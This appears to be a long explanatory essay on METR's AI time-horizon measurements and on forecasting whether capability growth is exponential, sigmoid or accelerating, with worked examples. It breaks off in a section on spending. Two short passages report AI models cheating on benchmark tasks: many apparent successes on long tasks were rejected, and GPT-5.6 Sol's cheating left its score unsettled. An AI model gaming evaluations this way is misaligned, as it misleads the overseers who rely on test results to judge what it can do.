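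The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. These changes lowered the start of the trend line and raised its end, making it steeper. In the three-system example, shortening only the oldest system's horizon by 35% would reduce the doubling time from 6.7 months to 5.7.

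METR considers the new suite an improvement, and 131 days lies within the old range of uncertainty. But METR says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and the new ones probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the two doubling times probably measure slightly different things. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this offers limited reassurance because METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 and used its old estimates for them in both lines.

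In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In October, METR's fit to data since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

By then the suite had too few hard tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours, and when a system solves most of the long ones, there is little evidence of where its success rate would drop. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May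 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cheating is also a bigger problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

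METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information. (Some coverage says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is roughly the line since 2023; the headline figure in 2025 was seven months.)

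The update also includes work that calls for judgment, where the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Are the tasks realistic?

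In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can grade them, they involve no other people or AI systems, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the AI acts on it. METR rated half of the longer tasks as messier, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of that half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

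METR replies that success on the messier tasks rose at a similar pace. That is a good answer to the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest problems, but a weaker one for ordinary office work because, as Second Thoughts observed, even METR's messier tasks are tidy by comparison.

Another METR experiment shows how much a time horizon depends on whose work is timed. On real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintain the code, and the AI systems' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. So an eight-hour time horizon means roughly eight hours of work for a newcomer, which someone who knows the code might finish in half an hour to an hour and a half. METR recommends comparing the systems with a new hire or freelancer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed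 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, far below what a week-long horizon would suggest.

Training may widen the gap between test results and real work. If a program can grade a task, AI companies can train models on similar tasks, and they do so extensively. Kwa thinks this makes it hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overstate real-world performance.

Witkin also suspects that some models have seen the answers. Using METR's records, Witkin estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have public solutions. METR counts about 15% of the enlarged suite as public. When it left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of that drop came from a few research problems on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't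 trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

### The human testers

Witkin is more worried about the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slower testers earned more. Witkin estimates that METR had only about three successful timings per task.

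The pay is less of a problem than Witkin suggests, because there were bonuses for speed. By Witkin's own account, the fastest person on a task received a bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time testers spent on it. If a task took four hours on average, the bonus was four hours' pay, so anyone with a chance of winning had a good reason to hurry.

The small number of timings is a weakness. METR's analysis suggests that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that look longest will be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

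Even a large error of this kind wouldn't erase the long-run trend. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes took about 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. If o3's figure were three times too high, there would have been about 10.1 doublings, and the average doubling time would be about seven months instead of six. The recent acceleration is more sensitive to such errors because it covers a much shorter period and depends on the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Kwa credits this point to a colleague at METR, Tom Cunningham.

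### The 50% bar

When the Mythos result appeared in May, many people online took it as a sign that AI progress was getting out of hand. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address. He noted that the version requiring 80% success looks much less alarming.

METR would need a far larger benchmark to measure 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could reach 99%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. The formula still gives a 99% horizon of 47 seconds for the system in the worked example, but 50 attempts at five tasks can't show whether a system fails only one time in a hundred.

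METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That's reasonable, but those two horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve, as Kwa acknowledges.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks are which, or who can easily check the results, may get a lot of value from such a system. Marcus's objection is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

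### Other kinds of work

A time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

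METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects. If the horizon for screen-based work is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but also doubles every four months, it is about two years behind. But if it doubles more slowly, the gap will keep growing.

Human time isn't always a good guide to how hard a task is for AI systems, either. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier critique, Marcus and Ernest Davis called the premise flawed. AI systems fail at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, yet quickly do other jobs that would take people an extremely long time. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why. But *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clear trend across very different tasks as a sign that METR is measuring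 something real.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI systems from the systems' results and comparing it with the time humans take. The two correlate well overall, but between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Lee gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of that rise falls within the two-to-30-minute range, so it may represent less progress than it appears to on the chart.

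### Capability indexes

An index avoids human times altogether. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard version, a model with ability $C$ taking a benchmark with difficulty $D$ has an expected score of

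$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. But METR gets the difficulty of a task from human times, while an index estimates difficulty and ability together from the models' scores.

Overlapping results let an index compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for two benchmarks, one old and one new. Model A takes only the old one and scores 50%, model C takes only the new one and scores 50%, and model B scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. B's scores put it two units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and two units below that of the new one, so B is two units ahead of A, and C is two units ahead of B and four ahead of A. The scale is arbitrary, so whoever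 makes the index can choose the zero point and the size of a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

By Epoch's estimate, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb for converting this into time horizons: among the models METR has measured, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. So 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase:

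| Year | Index points gained | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 28 | 49 |
| 3 | 42 | 338 |

The index rises by the same amount each year while the time horizon grows exponentially, but both measure the same progress. The index's rise implies that the time horizon doubles every 130 days, close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. Small differences on the index can look large when converted to time horizons. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, which would mean the time horizon grew nearly tenfold a year instead of sevenfold.

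The Mythos result, for example, seemed to break the trend on METR's chart, but Marcus pointed to a graph by Naam that showed the model not far off the trend on Epoch's index. Some of the difference may also come from the ceiling on what METR can measure, since Epoch's index draws on many other benchmarks.

### Choosing the vertical axis

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good vertical axis for AI capability. To say that progress is exponential or slowing down, a forecaster needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores don't provide this. A model that scores higher than another is probably better, but Lewis explains that the scores don't show how much better, because a small gain in score could reflect a very large improvement in ability or almost none.

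This is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of intelligence, or to arguing from an index that AI is now "twice as capable". It is weaker against the narrower claim that the length of software tasks an AI system can complete doubles every few months. Hours are a real unit, and the claim can be true even if a ten-hour task isn't ten times as hard as a one-hour task. A forecaster who needs to know when AI will handle month-long software projects can reasonably use METR's axis, while someone interested in the cost of research might prefer an axis in dollars.

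METR has tried that as well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human labour buy the same improvement. METR tested six models in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although its time horizon is over three hours. The results show how different a model can look on another axis, though they come from only one contest and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

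Researchers have also tried to connect the scales. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI results and calibrates it against known human times to predict how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. This would save a lot of money, but the predictions depend on the relationship between difficulty and human time staying the same for new kinds of work. A high position on an index also does not guarantee useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index, but when Hong tried them on real tasks from the organisation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

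## Why the same data fit different curves

A forecaster who has chosen a vertical axis still has to choose a curve. METR draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Others have fitted the same time horizons with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that begin like an exponential and flatten towards a ceiling. Still others use superexponential curves, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, or piecewise lines that change slope at some date. Most of these curves fit the past measurements reasonably well but give very different forecasts.

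### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

An exponential with growth rate $r$ follows $x(t) = x_0 e^{rt}$. A sigmoid with the same early growth and a ceiling $K$ follows

$$s(t) = \frac{x(t)}{1 + x(t)/K}.$$

While $x$ is tiny compared with $K$, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. The sigmoid is below the exponential by a fraction $s/K$ of the exponential's value, which is also the share of its ceiling that the sigmoid has reached. So a sigmoid at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential.

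Suppose that a time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every year:

| Year | Exponential (minutes) | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 942 |

In year 8 the three columns are still within about 25% of each other. METR's estimates for recent models can easily be off by a factor of two, and an error that large could hide the lower sigmoid's bend until year 10. By then that curve is at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, where it gains the most minutes per year. Its doubling time is already twice as long, because the growth rate, $r(1 - s/K)$, has fallen to $r/2$. Many measurements help less than it might seem, because METR tests every model on mostly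 the same tasks.

Estimating the ceiling is even harder than detecting the bend. If the early growth rate is known, a reading of 204 minutes in year 8 implies a ceiling of about 1,000 minutes, 250 implies about 10,000, and 256 implies no ceiling. METR gives this sensitivity to small differences as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid when the data cover only the left side of the curve. It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

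### A worked extrapolation

METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. To find when AI systems might reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, a forecaster first counts the doublings:

$$\log_2\frac{167 \times 60}{320} \approx 4.97.$$

The date then depends on the doubling time, and METR's data offer three, depending on which years the fit covers.

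| Years in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Days to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 974 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 651 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 442 | February 2027 |

The choice of years moves the date by 17 months. Starting the 131-day line at either end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) moves it by nine months, from April 2027 to January 2028. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters even less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's treatment of those times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which would shift the September 2027 date by about two months. The one bias the analysis couldn't test is that stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

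A fit that starts in 2024 assumes that the trend changed around then, so it amounts to the last segment of a piecewise line. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January revision, explicitly describes the trend this way, with time horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

A superexponential curve treats the shrinking doubling time as a lasting pattern. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 536 days instead of 655, so AI systems reach month-long tasks in May 2027. But the doubling times add up to only

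$$131 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 1{,}310 \text{ days},$$

so the time horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the horizon reaches a month in February 2027 and infinity that September, the same month in which the plain 131-day line reaches a month. Nobody can measure a 10% or 20% change per doubling with a handful of noisy points, so the forecaster mostly has to assume it.

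In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a record time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra, who now works at METR, wasn't sure whether growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was so uncertain that, as Lee pointed out at the time, the result could have been a sign of acceleration or a statistical artifact.

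Later measurements favour the faster lines, but they are hard to use. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The three lines in the table stood at about 11, 16 and 28 hours at the end of June, so the strictest scoring put the model on the slowest line and the other two put it far above the fastest.

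The November update by Kinniment and colleagues is somewhat easier to interpret. If finishing tasks of about a working week means a time horizon of around 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra was between the two faster lines, which were at about 25 and 53 hours when OpenAI released it in September, and well above the slowest, which was at 15. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* hadn't shown up by then.

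### The Wharton sigmoid

The best-known case for a plateau is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three University of Pennsylvania researchers. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and put the inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR's original paper had also considered a sigmoid, but put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani concluded that AI capabilities might plateau soon, though they also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the aim isn't to establish a rigorous forecast.

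The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the sigmoid because it scores both curves by their errors in the time horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimises those squared errors, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons.

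The two measures of error also weight old and new models very differently. Suppose a curve overestimates a 170-minute horizon by 20%. The squared error is $34^2$, or 1,156. If it overestimates GPT-2's two-second horizon twentyfold, it misses by less than a minute and the squared error is about 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error is much larger. So the Wharton sigmoid depends almost entirely on the newest few models, while METR's line has to fit all of them. This probably explains much of the disagreement about the inflection point. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They acknowledge most of this and say that the comparison "is not fair".

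A curve that depends this much on the latest models can change a lot with one more. The newest model in the preprint's data was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes on METR's original suite. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 days later, and METR estimated it at 289 minutes on the same suite. The preprint is dated seven weeks after METR published that estimate, but its 15 models don't include Opus 4.5.

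The height of the curve at its inflection point gives a rough idea of the ceiling, because a sigmoid is then halfway up. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 for Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes in June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. These are METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.5 and later models, as listed by Metavert:

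| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

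The single sigmoid failed within three months of the preprint. Every estimate is above the ceiling, and the one for Mythos is about five times as high. Part of the gap comes from METR's enlarged task suite, which gave some models longer horizons (GPT-5's rose by 55%). But raising the ceiling by 55% would take it only to about five hours, which is below the lower end of Mythos's interval.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which that failure doesn't refute. It separates the abilities of a basic language model from those added by training it to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The time horizon is

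$$h = \gamma_1 B(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 R(t)\bigr),$$

where $B$ and $R$ are sigmoids for basic and reasoning ability, and $R$ counts only for reasoning models. Because the two multiply, a new technology can take over as an older one flattens, and the combined curve can look exponential all the way through. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows as each component flattens, and levels off after the last one. In their fit, the inflection point for basic ability was in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was still ahead, in June 2026.

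This model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026. Growth from 173 minutes at METR's old pace would have reached only about six and a half hours by then, but Mythos was already at 17 hours in April, so both forecasts were probably far too low. If GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks, the plateau that was supposed to follow hasn't appeared either. Stacked sigmoids still fit the data, because they allow for further breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and METR's chart can't be used to predict one.

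### How long a trend should last

Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten but objects that this doesn't tell us when. Year after year, the United Nations wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the *World Energy Outlook* wrongly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. Alexander put the Wharton paper first in this list of premature sigmoids. He chose the cases because they were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. He also gives an example of a real plateau, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

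Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will plateau is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. He thinks forecasters only partly understand AI progress, because they know what data centres cost but not why larger models keep getting better. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's Law, under which a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

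The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's whole life. Let $a$ be the trend's age and $T$ its total lifespan, so that $u = a/T$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least $r$ times its present age again if $T \geq (1+r)a$, which is the same as $u \leq 1/(1+r)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{it lasts at least } r \text{ times its age again}) = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

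With $r = 1$ the chance is 50%, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Alexander says that a trend lasts this much longer "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it would last at least two more years was therefore $1/(1 + 2/7)$, or 78%.

The rule is calibrated over a trend's whole life, although it is too pessimistic early on and too optimistic near the end. Suppose a trend lasts exactly 12 years and someone applies the rule in the middle of each year. The rule gives a 50% chance that the trend will last at least as long again as it already has, which is true in the first six of the 12 years. It gives a one in three chance that the trend will continue for at least twice its current age, which is true only in the first four.

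The rule works badly when a trend's age carries no information about how long it will last. If a trend has a 10% chance of ending each year, however old it is, its median remaining life is always about six and a half years, but the rule would predict one more year for a one-year-old trend and 30 more for a 30-year-old one. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful for AI. People started arguing about METR's chart because the growth had become spectacular, and trends may attract the most attention shortly before they end.

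The starting date is a bigger problem for Alexander's 22%. He says a trend's age should be counted from its last change in shape. If reasoning models changed the trend in September 2024, it was only about 20 months old when he wrote, and the chance that it lasts less than two more years rises to about 55%. The rule also gives the chance of any change in shape, including acceleration.

If each line's age is counted from the start of its own fit, the rule gives the 196-day line in the worked extrapolation a 72% chance of lasting until it reaches month-long tasks. The chances for the 131-day and 89-day lines are 62% and 61%. A steeper line needs less time to reach that length but has a shorter history, and the two effects partly cancel out.

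### Testing the curves on later models

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and see how well they predict the data that came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, measured how far their predictions missed over the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

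On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted any one measure nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the current growth rate. The evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work, though Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

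None of the eight curves Epoch tested was a sigmoid, so although some of the piecewise lines could have picked up a slowdown, the test could not have found a ceiling. Epoch's researchers also already knew that scores had jumped when reasoning models appeared, which gave their best curve some benefit of hindsight. Ge and colleagues at Wharton divide the record at the same place as Epoch. They fit a sigmoid to the reasoning models' progress, while Epoch extends it as a straight line, so the two groups disagree almost entirely about the future.

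Another version of this problem came up in November. METR fitted a line with a change of slope to the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Two days later dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. A one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted quite well. The two fits diverge when extended, because a jump raises every later score by the same amount while a steeper slope adds more each year.

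The shape of a curve also depends on the vertical axis. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes may account for some of the acceleration on METR's chart, because the leading models crossed it around when growth seemed to speed up. It can't explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast well beyond 30 minutes.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, tests the shapes more directly, including one with a ceiling. It refits METR's task results with a Bayesian version of the method behind capability indexes, and lets ability rise over time along one of four curves. All four fitted about equally well, but they crossed two thresholds at very different dates:

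| Shape of the ability curve | Average date for month-long tasks | Average date for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in time horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, about the same as the 131-day line, yet it reaches the one-month mark a year later than the worked extrapolation. The refit must therefore either place current models lower or count a month as more hours. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI systems will automate coding. The group behind *AI 2027* published the model after that scenario.

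METR's staff replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that the older models should help rule out some of the shapes. The post's author then added those models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, though all of them fitted poorly around a visible kink in the trend near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

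The choice of curve also determines how much other errors matter. According to the post, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that models are much less reliable on a random task than on a typical one. METR disputes this, and a statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model. If the post is right, the date for month-long tasks at 80% success comes 11 months later on the quadratic curve and 20 months later on the linear one. Closing a tenfold gap takes the same number of doublings on either curve, but each doubling takes less time than the last on the quadratic curve and the same time on the linear one.

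## Reasons for expecting a trend to continue or break

Several curves fit past measurements about equally well, so a forecaster needs another reason to prefer one of them. That reason is usually a view about what has been pushing the measurements up and how long it can continue. AI research has one well-tested regularity that helps here, which links computing power to how well a language model predicts text. It covers only part of how spending leads to useful abilities. For the rest, proponents and sceptics rely on arguments about chips, algorithms, data and budgets, and on analogies to older technologies.

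### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage known as pre-training. The model gives every possible word a probability, and its prediction error is the logarithmic score of those probabilities, averaged over the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found that the error falls as a power of the computing power $C$ that goes into training. Roughly,

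$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a fall of 11%. Halving the error takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much. So each improvement costs many times more than the last, but the cost is predictable. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven powers of ten.

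"Law" is a generous word for this, since the formula is itself a fitted curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and fitted

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ the amount of text. The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The last term shrinks only with more text, so a bigger model can't fully make up for a shortage of it.

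Extrapolating from smaller models worked well for GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the finished model's error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Companies about to spend a great deal on one training run had good reason to trust their predictions of its error.

Customers pay for what a model can do, and that can change abruptly even when its error falls smoothly. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Someone who tracked only finished jobs would see almost no progress and then a leap. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many such leaps disappear when researchers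 give partial credit. That makes the leaps less mysterious, but a forecaster still needs to know how many steps a real job has and how error on ordinary text relates to mistakes on those steps. Average error is a poor guide to those mistakes, because the few words that make a proof work or fix a bug hardly affect the average. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

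METR's time horizons are linked even less directly to the scaling law, because METR plots them against calendar time. The law would support that trend only if computing power kept growing at a steady rate and lower error kept turning into longer tasks at a steady rate, and the law guarantees neither.

### What has driven the progress

The proponents' answer is that several things have been driving progress at once, and that one has taken over as another slowed.

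Computing power has contributed most visibly. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's supply of computing power for AI has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which means it has doubled about every five months. It could grow that fast because most of the ingredients already existed. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. Huge amounts of text were already in digital form, and most office work already happened on computers.

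Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computing power. Based on a review of published estimates, Epoch AI estimates that this kind of progress makes pre-training several times more efficient each year. This gain multiplies the gain from adding computing power. If a company quadruples its computing power in a year and better algorithms triple what it gets from each unit, the effect is the same as using twelve times the computing power with the old algorithms.

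Reinforcement learning became important with the reasoning models of late 2024. A model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer, by working through a problem at length or trying it several times. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time, but the extra attempts are much less useful without a way to recognise a correct answer.

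The most recent addition is agents, programs such as Codex and Claude Code that split a large project into pieces a model can handle and feed the results back to it. Running them takes a lot of computing power, but companies are getting more out of their chips. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

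There is some evidence that these additions changed the trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. It links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The first change came before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but such break dates are uncertain, and companies were probably using reinforcement learning more heavily before they released products that relied on it.

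### Money, chips and data

Sceptics reply that every one of these drivers is finite. Spending is the clearest case. Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising about fourfold a year, by Epoch's estimate. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. If that figure quadrupled every year, it would grow as follows:

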